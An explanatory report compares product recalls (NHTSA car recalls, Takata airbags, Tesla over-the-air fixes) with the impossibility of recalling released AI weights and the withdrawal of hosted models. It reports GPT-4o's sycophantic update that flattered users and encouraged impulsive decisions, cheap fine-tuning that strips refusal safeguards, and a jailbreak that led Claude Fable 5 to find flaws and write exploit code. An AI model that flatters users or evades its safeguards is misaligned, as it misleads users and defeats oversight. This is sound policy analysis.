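# Why released AI model weights and spread AI capabilities cannot be recalled

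## What a recall does and what it assumes

In a product recall, the maker, or a regulator acting in its place, tries to retrieve, repair, replace or disable goods such as cars, medicines, toys or food that turn out to be dangerous after people have bought them. Researchers and governments also use the word for artificial intelligence, mostly to say that a recall is impossible because nobody can get back all the copies of a model's weights (the file of numbers that makes it work) once a developer has published them.

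### The steps of a recall

Definitions of a recall differ between regulators and between kinds of product. Astvansh, Antia and Tellis (2024), in *What Is (and Isn’t) a Product Recall?*, reviewed 510 reports and interviewed 25 practitioners to find what the definitions share. In their account, a recall starts when a firm discovers a potential defect, continues through the public notice, and ends only when the firm has remedied every defective unit.

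American law sets out the sequence for cars in some detail. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) oversees these recalls and describes them in *Motor Vehicle Safety Defects and Recalls*, a booklet for owners revised in 2017. NHTSA defines a safety defect as a problem that poses an unreasonable risk and may exist in a group of vehicles of the same design or manufacture. Manufacturers start most recalls themselves, often after their own tests find a fault. NHTSA finds other defects by reading owners' complaints. No set number of complaints triggers an investigation; staff weigh them against how many of the vehicles exist and how long they have been on the road.

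Supply then has to stop. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) regulates household goods in the United States. Under its *Recall Checklist* (2021), a firm halts production, identifies the affected product codes, date codes and model numbers, isolates its stock, and tells distributors and shops to stop selling. The firm also chooses and tests a remedy, and permanently marks reworked units so that nobody mistakes them for defective ones.

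A car manufacturer then writes to every registered owner, explains the hazard and says where to have it corrected. It must offer a free repair, a free replacement or a refund less depreciation. Afterwards NHTSA monitors the completion rate, the share of recalled vehicles that the manufacturer has remedied. If the recall seems to be going badly, the agency can investigate it, and the manufacturer may then have to include more vehicles or change the repair.

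A withdrawal does less than a recall, because it stops further supply but does nothing about units already sold. *Food incidents, product withdrawals and recalls*, from Britain's Food Standards Agency, says that in a withdrawal, a business removes unsafe food from the supply chain before it reaches consumers, while in a recall the business also advises consumers to return the food or throw it away. The European Commission's *Recall process from A to Z* (2021) makes the same distinction for other consumer goods, but the US Food and Drug Administration's *Recalls Background and Definitions* reserves "market withdrawal" for products with violations too minor to bring legal action. The ordinary sense is the useful one for AI. A developer that deletes its model from a download site has withdrawn it, but everyone who had already downloaded the model still has it.

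### Four assumptions

Recalls work only under conditions that the rules for cars and toys mostly assume. Somebody must be able to count the units and find them. The maker must have a remedy it can apply. The people who hold the units must accept the remedy, or an authority must be able to make them. And the harm done before the remedy arrives must be limited enough that money can compensate for it.

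Cars are easy to count and find. Each has a 17-digit identification number. According to NHTSA's question-and-answer page *Vehicle Recalls*, manufacturers combine their sales records with current state registrations to reach owners, and must notify them within 60 days of telling the agency about the recall. States don't register child seats, so makers rely on lists of customers who sent in their details, and on advertisements and posters. The number of seats is still fixed because owners can't copy them, whereas anyone with a file of model weights can copy it without its maker knowing.

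A recall can open before a remedy exists. NHTSA's lookup service has a status for cars in this position, and NHTSA tells their owners that "patience is the only alternative". The manufacturer must send these owners an interim notice with any steps that lower the risk in the meantime. Owners lose the right to a free remedy once a car is more than 15 years old. A manufacturer that cannot repair a car can take it back and refund the owner, which removes the hazard from the road. Taking back a digital file does not remove the hazard, because the holder can hand over the file and still keep a copy.

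The owner of a recalled car has good reason to accept the repair, since it is free and the owner is usually among the people at risk. Many owners still do not act. The European Commission reports that firms generally recover a low proportion of recalled products from consumers, because people never hear of the recall or do not react when they do. A person who keeps an AI model in order to misuse it has less reason to cooperate, since the danger falls on other people and the missing safeguard may be the very feature that person wants.

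The condition about harm explains why recall law can allow delay. A dealer has no duty to repair a car before the remedy is ready, and an owner injured by the defect can still sue, because a recall leaves other legal remedies in place. This makes sense when each defective unit threatens a few people and courts can put a price on the damage. Partial success is also worthwhile in that case, since fixing 90 of every 100 cars removes roughly 90 per cent of the danger. But if a single copy of a model's weights is enough for a catastrophe and any holder can make more copies, erasing 90 of 100 copies would deter some would-be misusers and barely hinder a determined one.

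### What a person with the weights can do

An AI model takes an input, such as a typed question, and computes an output. The weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine the output. According to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, the model works through many examples during training, and the weights take on values that serve the developer's objective. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Yet the result is a file, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model.

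Users of a hosted model never get that file. They send requests over the internet, through a website or an interface for other programs, and the weights stay on servers that the developer or its partners control. Some developers let customers fine-tune a hosted model, that is, train it further on a smaller set of data to change its behaviour, without releasing the weights. An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has published for anyone to download. People often call such models "open source", but *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that many developers publish the weights while holding back the training data or the full code. A licence may forbid certain uses, but Özcan and colleagues doubt that such terms restrict users much, and cite reports that Chinese military researchers used Meta's open-weight models despite an explicit prohibition.

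Someone who has downloaded a model's weights needs nothing more from the developer. They can run the model on their own machine or on rented hardware, which keeps their data private and prevents the developer from seeing what they do. They can copy the file and pass it on. The French company Mistral AI released its model Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent, a system in which users send pieces of a file directly to one another and no single party controls distribution. The holder of the file can also compress the model by storing its weights as less precise numbers (quantization) or by deleting some of them (pruning), merge it with other models, or fine-tune it, for example on a language missing from the original training data. All this takes far less money and skill than training a model from scratch.

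Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards, often at low cost. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite an experiment in which researchers undid that training in Llama 2-Chat 70B, a large open-weight model from Meta, for under $200 of computing. The developer of a hosted model can watch for such attempts and cut off the customer. Toh and Jain list what a host can do after release: monitor use, limit how many requests a user makes, revoke access, update the safeguards, investigate abuse and retire the model. A developer that publishes the weights gives up each of these powers "with respect to that copy". It can still apply these controls to the copy on its own servers, but a user who dislikes them can switch to another copy.

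The term "recall" fits hosted and downloaded models oddly. Astvansh and colleagues find that regulators apply it to goods and not to services, although a software update counts as a recall if it repairs a safety defect in a product. By that usage, a hosted model is a service, so its developer changes it rather than recalls it. A downloaded file is closer to a good, in that the user has it and the maker does not, but recall procedures are least effective for such files.

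### The file, its derivatives and the capability

People who say that AI cannot be recalled may be referring to the file, its derivatives or a capability. The file, the most literal of these meanings, is the exact weights that the developer published. A derivative is a model that someone makes from another model's weights by further training, merging or compression. A capability is something a model can do, such as finding security flaws in software, and a quite different model may share it.

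Deleting the file would not delete its derivatives. Each has different weights and often a different name, so a search for exact copies of the original will miss it. Toh and Jain add that a safety evaluation of the original does not carry over to the derivatives. The developer tests one model before release, other people turn it into many, and nobody has to test those before use. The clearest case is an evaluation of whether a model refuses harmful requests, because fine-tuning removes refusal more easily than other behaviors. An evaluation is more useful if the testers first attack the safeguards by fine-tuning, and Toh and Jain call this the test that matters for any open-weight release.

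Erasing the file and every derivative would not remove the capability either. A model can gain some of another model's abilities by training on its outputs, without a copy of its weights. This is called distillation. Hosted models also produce outputs, so a capability can spread from a model whose file never left the developer's servers. Other developers may also arrive at the capability independently, or the cost of reaching it may fall until many can afford it. This spread to more actors is called diffusion. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the leading closed models are less than a year ahead of the leading open-weight ones on prominent benchmarks. If that gap persists, keeping weights private gives others time to prepare defences before a new capability becomes widely available. The estimate is an average over many tests, and the gap for any particular dangerous skill could be longer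 or shorter.

This also affects how much recalling the file would achieve, if a recall were possible. NTIA judges open-weight models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add beyond that from closed models, other technologies and already published weights. Erasing a model does little good when people can download an equally capable one. Bengio and colleagues caution that this reasoning can mislead over time, because the small risks added by successive releases can add up to a large increase in total risk.

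### What the 2026 report claims about irreversibility

Bengio and colleagues write that, after public release, "there is no way to implement a wholesale rollback of all existing copies". A rollback ordinarily replaces the current version of a hosted program or model with an earlier one. The host makes the change once, on its own servers, and every user gets the older version. The host cannot do this to files on other people's machines. The claim is not based on an experiment and doesn't need one, because a downloaded file is complete and has no connection back to its developer.

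The words "wholesale" and "all" matter because partial measures are possible. The same chapter's blunter claim that weights "cannot be recalled" goes too far if a recall includes such measures. Platforms such as Hugging Face and GitHub, where developers publish models and code, can delete a model, and Bengio and colleagues regard this as a significant barrier to many casual misusers. Motivated people can still obtain the model if someone has rehosted it or kept a local copy. Someone almost certainly has done so for a famous model, but this may not be true of an obscure one, and GitHub told NTIA that anything posted online is obscure by default. NTIA also notes that large and heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, which can receive takedown requests. A developer can also publish a corrected version, which some users will install, but cannot guarantee that the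 rest will.

Bengio and colleagues accept that the benefits of publishing a model may outweigh the added risk when it is too weak to be dangerous. But because a release cannot be undone, any decision to hold a model back has to come before the upload. NTIA observes that researchers do most of their work on the capabilities of open models after release, so the findings that would have justified a restriction may appear only once the weights are out.

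## How many recalled cars and consumer products are ever fixed

Cars come close to meeting the conditions for a successful recall, yet about four in ten recalled cars in the United States are still unrepaired a year after the remedy becomes available. The unrepaired share is far larger among household goods that have reached people's homes, although many of those products are no longer in use.

### The completion rate for cars

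The best figures for cars come from NHTSA's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025). It covers 3,297 recalls of cars, vans and light trucks that manufacturers began between 2010 and 2022, involving about 336 million vehicles in all. For each recall the agency calculates:

completion rate = vehicles remedied ÷ (vehicles recalled − vehicles exported, stolen, scrapped or otherwise unavailable) × 100

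The count of remedied vehicles includes those that a dealer inspected and found to need no repair. The subtraction removes vehicles that the manufacturer has no realistic chance of fixing. NHTSA gets all these numbers from the manufacturers and cannot verify them, so a company that wrote off more cars as scrapped would report a higher rate without repairing any more.

To combine the repair rates of several recalls, NHTSA weights each by the recall's size. Its example uses two Fiat Chrysler recalls from 2020. The company fixed all of roughly 700 vehicles in one and 86 per cent of roughly 3,000, or 2,580, in the other. The combined rate is therefore 3,280 out of 3,700, or 89 per cent. A plain average would be 93 per cent because it counts both recalls equally. The weighting matters a good deal in practice because more than a quarter of the recalls covered fewer than 600 vehicles each, while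 the largest covered over 5 million.

On the weighted measure, the major manufacturers had remedied 61 per cent of recalled vehicles by the fifth quarter of the recall. The rate was lowest in 2015, at 52 per cent, and highest in 2022, at 69 per cent. NHTSA uses the fifth quarter for every recall because some companies go on reporting for much longer than others, so these figures leave out repairs made after about 15 months. But many cars are never repaired. The California Office of Traffic Safety (2026) puts the national backlog at 53.2 million vehicles with at least one unrepaired recall, or one in five on the road.

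### Delay, age and manufacturer

NHTSA tested thirteen factors that might predict a recall's completion rate and kept three: how long owners wait for a remedy, the age of the oldest vehicle in the recall, and the manufacturer. A statistical model using only these factors came within ten percentage points of the true rate for 61 per cent of recalls (coincidentally the same figure as the overall completion rate). Much remains unexplained, and the agency has no data on owners' incomes, where they live or how dangerous they think the defect is, and no good measure of how dangerous it really is.

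Roughly 80 per cent of recall repairs are completed when the manufacturer tells owners within 60 days that a repair is ready, compared with roughly 50 per cent when the repair takes a year to become available. NHTSA suggests that people who ask for a repair and find it unavailable become frustrated or lose interest. Waiting may not explain the whole difference, because some of the slowest remedies were for old cars, which have low completion rates anyway.

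Newer cars are much more likely to be fixed after a recall, according to two NHTSA tables that give completion rates by the oldest model year in each recall. The tables should match, but their figures differ. For recalls issued in 2022, the completion rate in one table is 42.1 per cent where the oldest vehicles were 2015 models and 84.9 per cent where they were 2023 models. In the other, the rates are 37.6 and 87.8 per cent. The widest disagreement is over 2017 models recalled in 2022, with 72.8 per cent in one table and 86.0 per cent in the other. NHTSA attributes the age difference to new cars going back to the manufacturer's own dealers for warranty work and servicing, while older cars change hands, lose value and go to other garages.

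Another table groups the recalls by the age of the oldest vehicle, and its numbers contradict NHTSA's text, which describes repair rates falling steadily with age. The table gives 84.1 per cent for vehicles up to three years old, 34.2 per cent for those aged four to nine, and 62.6 per cent for those aged ten or more. The most likely explanation is a labelling error. In the 2018 recalls, for instance, every model year aged four to nine has a rate of at least 55.8 per cent in NHTSA's longer table, so their average cannot be the 40.4 per cent printed for that group. The other four years have the same problem. If the labels on the two older groups have been swapped, the rates do fall with age, from 84.1 to 62.6 to 34.2 per cent.

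The share of recalled cars that are fixed also varies widely by manufacturer. From 2018 to 2022, average rates ranged from 49.0 per cent at BMW to more than 80 per cent at Subaru, and the lowest rate for a single year was 24.5 per cent, at Mercedes-Benz in 2019. NHTSA warns against using these figures to rank manufacturers, since some had to recall older cars or wait longer for parts. BMW's rate was 83.6 per cent for its 2021 recalls and 29.5 per cent for its 2022 recalls, which suggests that the particular recall can matter more than the manufacturer.

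### The Takata airbags

The recall of airbags made by the Japanese supplier Takata combined old cars, scarce parts and a lethal defect. Takata's inflators filled the airbags with gas by burning ammonium nitrate, which breaks down after years of heat and humidity. It can then burn too fast, bursting the inflator and throwing metal fragments at the people in the car. The recall is the largest vehicle recall in US history. According to NHTSA, it covers about 67 million airbags in the United States, in tens of millions of vehicles from 19 manufacturers.

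Nobody could supply that many replacements at once. NHTSA therefore ran a Coordinated Remedy Program, the first of its kind, which sorted the vehicles into 12 priority groups for parts, mainly by age and exposure to hot, humid weather. Manufacturers had to have parts ready for the most dangerous group by the end of March 2016 and for the last by the end of September 2020. Some owners first received a new inflator of the same defective design, which was less likely to explode than the old one but had to be replaced later.

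Repairs went slowly at first, and Carrier Management (2017) reported that 64 per cent of the vehicles in the Takata airbag recalls were still unrepaired in September 2017. Every major manufacturer with Takata recalls except Land Rover had a lower completion rate for them than for its other recalls. NHTSA found that Mercedes-Benz had completed 12.2 per cent of its Takata repairs and 70.2 per cent of its other recall repairs.

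These comparisons are with recalls of mostly newer cars. *Update on the State of the Takata Airbag Recalls* (Buretta, 2020), a report by the programme's independent monitor, makes a fairer comparison with recalls of cars of similar age. After 18 months, the Takata completion rates were 120 to 200 per cent higher. By December 2020, the rate had reached 79 per cent across the first ten priority groups, and manufacturers had repaired or otherwise accounted for about 50 million inflators.

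Much of the work was finding the owners. Once a recall of older cars passed 60 per cent completion, the registration records were wrong for about half of the vehicles still unrepaired, so manufacturers turned to insurers, repair shops, utility bills and sightings of licence plates. Buretta's team also sent canvassers door to door in Houston, where 85 per cent of the owners they spoke to booked a repair. Some owners were also put off by the inconvenience. A software fault may need only a remote update, but a technician has to replace an inflator by hand, and half of the owners surveyed would travel no more than ten miles for the repair. When canvassers could offer a repair at home or at work, three quarters of the resulting repairs were done there.

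The source of the message mattered too. Letters carrying the state motor vehicle department's logo roughly tripled the repair rate in Arkansas and Ohio, compared with similar states without the letters. Buretta was assessing a programme he helped to run, and these were not randomised trials. Still, several states saw jumps of about the same size soon after the letters went out, so the letters probably caused most of the increase.

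Many recalled vehicles are still unrepaired. CARFAX, which sells vehicle histories, counted 5.7 million vehicles with unrepaired Takata airbags in figures that Carrier Management (2025) published in April 2025. The count was still above 5 million in February 2026, according to Carrier Management (2026), and the latest figure, in Dealership Guy's *Nearly 5 million vehicles need Takata airbags replaced*, is 4.8 million. The figures are for vehicles, some of which have two defective airbags.

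Michigan Public (2026) attributes to NHTSA a figure of about 98 per cent of affected vehicles repaired. That conflicts with CARFAX's 4.8 million if both measure the same thing, because 4.8 million is more than a tenth of the roughly 40 million vehicles originally recalled. Part of the difference may arise because NHTSA has, since 2022, let manufacturers apply to place some airbags in separate categories, including those whose owners refuse the repair or never respond. These airbags are no longer counted as remaining, but the cars may well still be on the road. CARFAX's number is therefore the better guide to how many people are exposed.

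NHTSA has confirmed 28 deaths in the United States, and at least 400 people have reported injuries. The death toll was 18 when Buretta wrote in December 2020, including two people who died in crashes that August and September, years after the first recalls. In February 2026, Fiat Chrysler's American company told owners of all its unrepaired vehicles with Takata airbags to stop driving them. NHTSA's *FCA Issues “Do Not Drive” Warning* lists about 225,000 such vehicles and more than 6.6 million inflators that the company had already replaced.

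Carmakers are still recalling Takata airbags. Claims Journal's *Honda, Toyota Recalling 1.6 Million Vehicles Over Takata Airbag Rupture Risk* (2026) reports that in November the two companies recalled vehicles whose inflators contain a drying agent. All the earlier deaths involved inflators without one, and none of the newly recalled inflators is known to have ruptured. Honda and Toyota acted on tests and simulations that pointed to future deterioration. They could warn owners before anyone was hurt, but Toyota does not expect to have replacement parts until early 2027.

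American owners can mostly ignore a recall. EconoTimes' *Takata Fund Trustee Urges States To Require Recall Completion* (2026) describes letters that Eric Green, the trustee of a fund that compensates Takata victims, sent on 1 December to officials in 56 states and territories. He asked them to refuse registration renewals, inspections and transfers of ownership until the airbag has been replaced. No state is known to have agreed. The proposal would reach later owners whom the manufacturer cannot trace, because they have to deal with the registration office even if they don't read their post.

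### Toys, cribs and other household goods

No registration office records who owns household products such as toasters. In July 2017 the Consumer Product Safety Commission held a workshop on why so many of its recalls fall short. *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Report* (Williams, 2018) summarises the figures that staff presented there. Across 865 closed cases from fiscal years 2014 to 2016, firms had corrected 65 per cent of recalled units, a share the agency calls the correction rate.

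The 65 per cent rate for household goods is slightly higher than the rate for cars, but it includes unsold goods still with manufacturers, distributors and shops. Firms can collect this stock without having to persuade customers to respond. Among consumers, the rate was only about 6 per cent, according to the agency's slides from the workshop.

A hypothetical recall shows how the two figures fit together. Suppose a firm recalls 10,000 heaters, of which 6,300 are still in warehouses and shops and 3,700 are in homes. It retrieves all the unsold heaters and 222 (6 per cent) of those in homes. The overall rate is 65 per cent, although the firm never retrieves 3,478 of the 3,700 heaters in homes. If the firm had found the fault after selling every heater, the same response from customers would have produced a rate of 6 per cent. A high overall rate may therefore mean mainly that the firm found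 the fault early.

Heiden Associates' *Recall Effectiveness Research* (2003), a literature review for the commission, describes a task force that advised the commission in 1980 to report consumers' units separately from those still in the supply chain. The review also covers a 1988 analysis by the economists Dennis Murphy and Paul Rubin of about 100 recalls. The few factors that predicted success in their model included the share of units already in consumers' hands and the share of consumers whom the firm had notified directly.

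Correction rates are also low for children's products, even though parents have strong reasons to act. CPSC's *Recall Notification Technology* (2012) examined 32 recalls of cribs and strollers, covering more than 13 million units sold at an average price of $188. On average, the firms had corrected 15 per cent. Many of the products were no longer in use because children had outgrown them. When the staff counted only those they estimated were still in use, allowing for hand-me-downs and second-hand sales, the average rose to 20 per cent. The safety group Kids In Danger reported a correction rate of 22 per cent for children's products recalled in 2022.

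Most of these parents never received a letter or a call. Firms tried to contact only about 467,000 customers directly, presumably because they had no contact details for the others. Better records help. CPSC cites an evaluation of a 1993 rule that made manufacturers of child car seats include a postage-paid registration card. The share of buyers who registered rose from 3 per cent to an average of 27 per cent, and the repair rate for recalled seats rose from 13.8 to 21.5 per cent. A home-shopping retailer that had its customers' contact details reported a 60 per cent response to its recalls.

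The share of recalled products recovered also depends on price. A British review in 2000 found that recalls usually recovered under 10 per cent of items costing less than £10, compared with 44 to 51 per cent of more expensive items. Few people will post a cheap product back when they can throw it away.

### What the rate leaves out

A recalled product counts as uncorrected if its owner throws it away, even though it no longer endangers them. The 1980 task force's survey on asbestos-lined hair dryers showed how large this effect could be. Heiden Associates report that 27 people, or 85 per cent of respondents who found they had an affected dryer, stopped using it. Nine threw the dryer away, 13 kept it unused, and only five took up the remedy. By the official measure, the recall's success rate would have been about 16 per cent.

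Most owners in the same survey had heard about the asbestos, but only 44 per cent of those who had heard checked their own dryer, and nobody knows how many of the rest were breathing fibres. The survey was also small and relied on self-reports. Owners who have put a dryer away in a cupboard can start using it again or give it to a jumble sale. The correction rate understates what a recall achieves, but we can't assume that most of the missing units are safely out of use.

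The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised the commission in *Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2020) for relying on this rate alone. GAO gave the example of a toy from a fast-food meal. Parents who hear of the recall and throw the toy away have removed the hazard, but they are not counted in the rate. GAO suggested additional measures, such as how many owners a firm contacts directly and how many people respond to its posts on social media. These would help to show whether the warning reached people, but they are weaker evidence that anyone is safer, because someone can watch a video about a faulty crib without fixing it.

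GAO also found gaps in the data behind the rate. Firms are supposed to send the commission a progress report every month during a recall. In the cases GAO examined, a quarter of firms sent fewer than half of the required reports. The commission received no updates on one recall from June 2018 to April 2019. The number of inspections the commission assigned also did not closely match the danger. Staff assigned 20 checks to a recall of 1,807 products with two reported injuries, but 15 to a recall of more than 217,000 products that was in a higher hazard class and involved 115 injuries.

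Some participants in the 2017 workshop wanted the agency to look at the number of incidents after a recall as well. That would better reflect the purpose of a recall, but the effect is harder to measure because crashes and injuries have many causes. In *Do Vehicle Recalls Reduce the Number of Accidents?* (2011), the economists Bae and Benítez-Silva combined American accident records with recalls of particular models. They estimated that a 10 per cent increase in a model's recall rate reduces its accidents by between 0.78 and 1.6 per cent. The effect was stronger for recalls of hazardous defects, and models with higher completion rates had fewer accidents in later years. Some of this could reflect differences between the owners of different models, or more careful driving after a warning letter, but both patterns are what we would expect if the repairs themselves prevent crashes.

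Recalls probably reduce accidents only modestly, because defects cause a small share of accidents and the cars that escape repair may be more dangerous than average. In the Takata recalls, the remaining vehicles are mostly old, with an average model year of 2007 according to NHTSA, and old inflators are the most likely to burst. Fixing 79 per cent of the inflators may therefore have removed less than 79 per cent of the danger. The repairs were still worth doing, because an inflator that has been replaced can no longer kill the people in that car.

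## Over-the-air car repairs and the withdrawal of hosted AI models

When a car's defect is in its software, the manufacturer can often send the repair to every car wirelessly, as an over-the-air update. The manufacturer needs no spare parts and owners do not have to take their cars anywhere, which removes two of the main causes of delay in the Takata recalls. The developer of a hosted AI model has an even easier job, because its users hold no copies that need updating.

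### Tesla's Autopilot recall

In December 2023 Tesla recalled all 2,031,220 cars in the United States that it had equipped with Autopilot. The system combines automatic steering, called Autosteer, with cruise control that adjusts to traffic. The driver must keep their hands on the wheel and stay ready to take over. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) describes the defect as controls that "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse", meaning the car might not do enough to keep the driver paying attention.

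NHTSA had been investigating since August 2021, at first because of eleven incidents involving stationary emergency vehicles and Teslas using Autosteer. It later identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse of the system seemed to play a part (*Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*, 2024). Tesla did not accept the agency's analysis but recalled the cars to end the investigation.

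Tesla began installing the corrected software in cars in production on 7 December, five days before it filed the recall. It planned to start updating customers' cars on or shortly after 12 December. According to Tesla's page for owners, *Update Vehicle Firmware to Prevent Driver Misuse of Autosteer*, cars with a cabin camera and recent Autopilot hardware came first and the rest followed. Tesla did not plan to mail the legally required letters until 10 February 2024, so many owners probably got the repair before the letter.

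The update reached most cars quickly. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that Tesla had updated 1,821,966 cars, or 89.7 per cent, by its first quarterly report. By the fifth quarter Tesla's completion rate was 98.4 per cent, compared with 61 per cent at the same point for the major manufacturers' recalls of 2010 to 2022. Tesla's rate reached 98.8 per cent at the end of 2025. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 24V554* (2026) shows a completion rate of 99.3 per cent by the middle of 2026 for another Tesla software recall, which covered 1.85 million cars that could fail to detect an unlatched bonnet.

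Tesla's remedy was also ready almost at once and many of its cars were fairly new, both of which raise completion rates. But even the newest cars that manufacturers recalled in 2022 had rates below 90 per cent, so over-the-air delivery probably accounts for much of the difference. Tesla's true rates may be a little higher than reported, because some of the 23,728 cars without the update may no longer be on the road. Tesla reported that none of the two million cars had been scrapped, stolen or exported, which is hard to believe when the oldest date from 2012.

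### Whether the update cured the defect

A completion rate doesn't show whether the remedy works. On 25 April 2024, when Tesla had updated about nine in ten cars, NHTSA opened a second investigation, called a recall query, to find out whether the update worked. NHTSA's letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), lists 20 crashes of cars that already had the update. In nine, the car struck a vehicle, object or person in its path. In six, the car lost grip on a slippery surface. In the other five, the driver had accidentally cancelled Autosteer while the cruise control stayed on.

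Twenty crashes do not prove that the update failed, because it may have prevented others. The number means little without the distance driven, and NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly mileage on Autopilot, separately for cars with and without the update. The agency's own tests are stronger evidence, because its engineers covered the cabin camera and found no difference between the old and new software in how soon the car began to warn the driver.

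One part of the remedy also depended on the owner. It was a setting that let drivers switch on Autopilot with one pull of the control instead of two. In this mode, an accidental tug on the wheel turns off the cruise control as well as the steering, and the car slows noticeably, which is the driver's cue to take over. This addressed the kind of mistake behind five of the 20 crashes. But a car could count as remedied with the setting off. Tesla left it off by default on cars already on the road, owners had to find it in a menu, and NHTSA's testers could change it while driving.

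The other parts of the repair were stricter attention checks near traffic lights and similar controls away from highways, closer monitoring just after the driver engages Autopilot, a one-week suspension for drivers who repeatedly ignore warnings, and larger alerts on some models. Tesla later changed the sensitivity of the monitoring that follows engagement. It also sent out updates to reduce skids on wet roads and collisions in turning lanes, and NHTSA asked why these weren't part of the recall. Unlike a new inflator fitted by a dealer, an over-the-air repair lets the carmaker make later changes, for better or worse, so the regulator has to keep checking what the repair consists of.

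NHTSA does not appear to have closed the inquiry, more than two and a half years after opening it. It has still not issued a finding on whether the remedy works.

Regulators sometimes accept software repairs. Quartz (2026) reports that in June NHTSA closed an investigation into a loss of power steering in about 376,000 Teslas, a problem Tesla had addressed with a remote update. The fault came from voltage irregularities and strain on circuit-board components, and software could adjust how the car handled both. The Autopilot defect was harder to fix because it involved drivers' attention, and an update can add warnings but cannot make drivers watch the road.

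Over-the-air updates can also fail to fix faults in cars without a human driver. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, filed a recall in December 2025 because its cars could pass stopped school buses that had their red lights flashing. The company reported that it had already updated every affected vehicle by 17 November. Yet NHTSA found that most of the incidents it had identified happened after that date, and it opened a recall query on 6 November 2026. CBT News puts the number of vehicles at 2,895. The update did not stop the violations, but it may have reduced their rate. The agency has not said how far the cars drove before and after the update.

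### GPT-4o's rollback and removal

The developer of a hosted model can sometimes go back to a version that worked instead of designing a repair. OpenAI did this in April 2025 with GPT-4o, then the main model in its chatbot ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the withdrawn update, which made the model flatter users excessively, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions.

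OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday it had decided something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. This reduced the problem without replacing the model. On Monday it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable. The Decoder (2025) reports that free users got the earlier version first and paying users later on Tuesday. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so in less than a week the company replaced the product for far more people than any car recall has covered.

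OpenAI could roll back its model without knowing exactly what had gone wrong. It initially thought that several changes had combined badly, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it kept investigating after the rollback. Tesla could not return to an earlier version, because its recall covered every version of Autosteer before the fix. A rollback works only if an earlier version lacks the fault, is otherwise acceptable, and is still available when someone notices the problem.

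In August 2025 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it introduced GPT-5. Users objected, and within days the company restored it for paying subscribers. Developers had been able to use it all along through the API, OpenAI's interface for other companies' programs.

OpenAI's second attempt to withdraw GPT-4o lasted. *GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 No Longer Available on ChatGPT* (Halder, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced the retirement on 29 January 2026 and removed the model from ChatGPT on 13 February. The company said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day, which would be half a million people if applied to the 500 million weekly users of April 2025. Some users had become emotionally attached to the model, and a California judge had consolidated 13 lawsuits alleging that it had caused psychological harm to minors. OpenAI had closed the route that most of the public used, but API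 access again stayed unchanged, so a developer could still build a chatbot on GPT-4o and offer it to the same people.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A government forced a more complete withdrawal in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic had released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public, and Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, was for a small group of organisations that Anthropic trusted to use it for cyber defence. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. To prevent people from using Fable 5 in this way, the company relied partly on classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block requests that look dangerous.

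Anthropic received the US export-control order at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. It did not require a general shutdown, according to CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The company disabled both models for everyone the same day, three days after launch. Anthropic says it had deployed one of them to hundreds of millions of people.

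The directive cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces it to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a "jailbreak", or a way around Fable's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government feared that hostile actors could do the same. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that officials had also asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted.

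Anthropic complied with the order but objected that a narrow jailbreak was no reason for "recalling a commercial model". It argued that applying that standard to everyone would practically stop new releases. Anthropic also tried the task from the Amazon report on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of the exploit. The directive covered none of these models. If these results are right, the public still had access to nearly all of the capability in the report after Fable was switched off.

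The government had a better case than those tests suggest. Fable is the same model as Mythos with more safeguards, so a flaw in the safeguards matters even if the first person to find it does nothing harmful. Testers spent thousands of hours before launch without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities, but Anthropic thought somebody would probably find one eventually. Officials can also justify a suspension on weaker evidence than a permanent ban, because they can lift a suspension if they turn out to be wrong. It is unclear whether their evidence met even that lower standard, because most of the public information about it comes from Anthropic, which had a strong interest in getting its product back.

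### The terms of return

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure (about 100, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026)). The government lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable on 30 June. Fable returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July, after 19 days, and soon afterwards to the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

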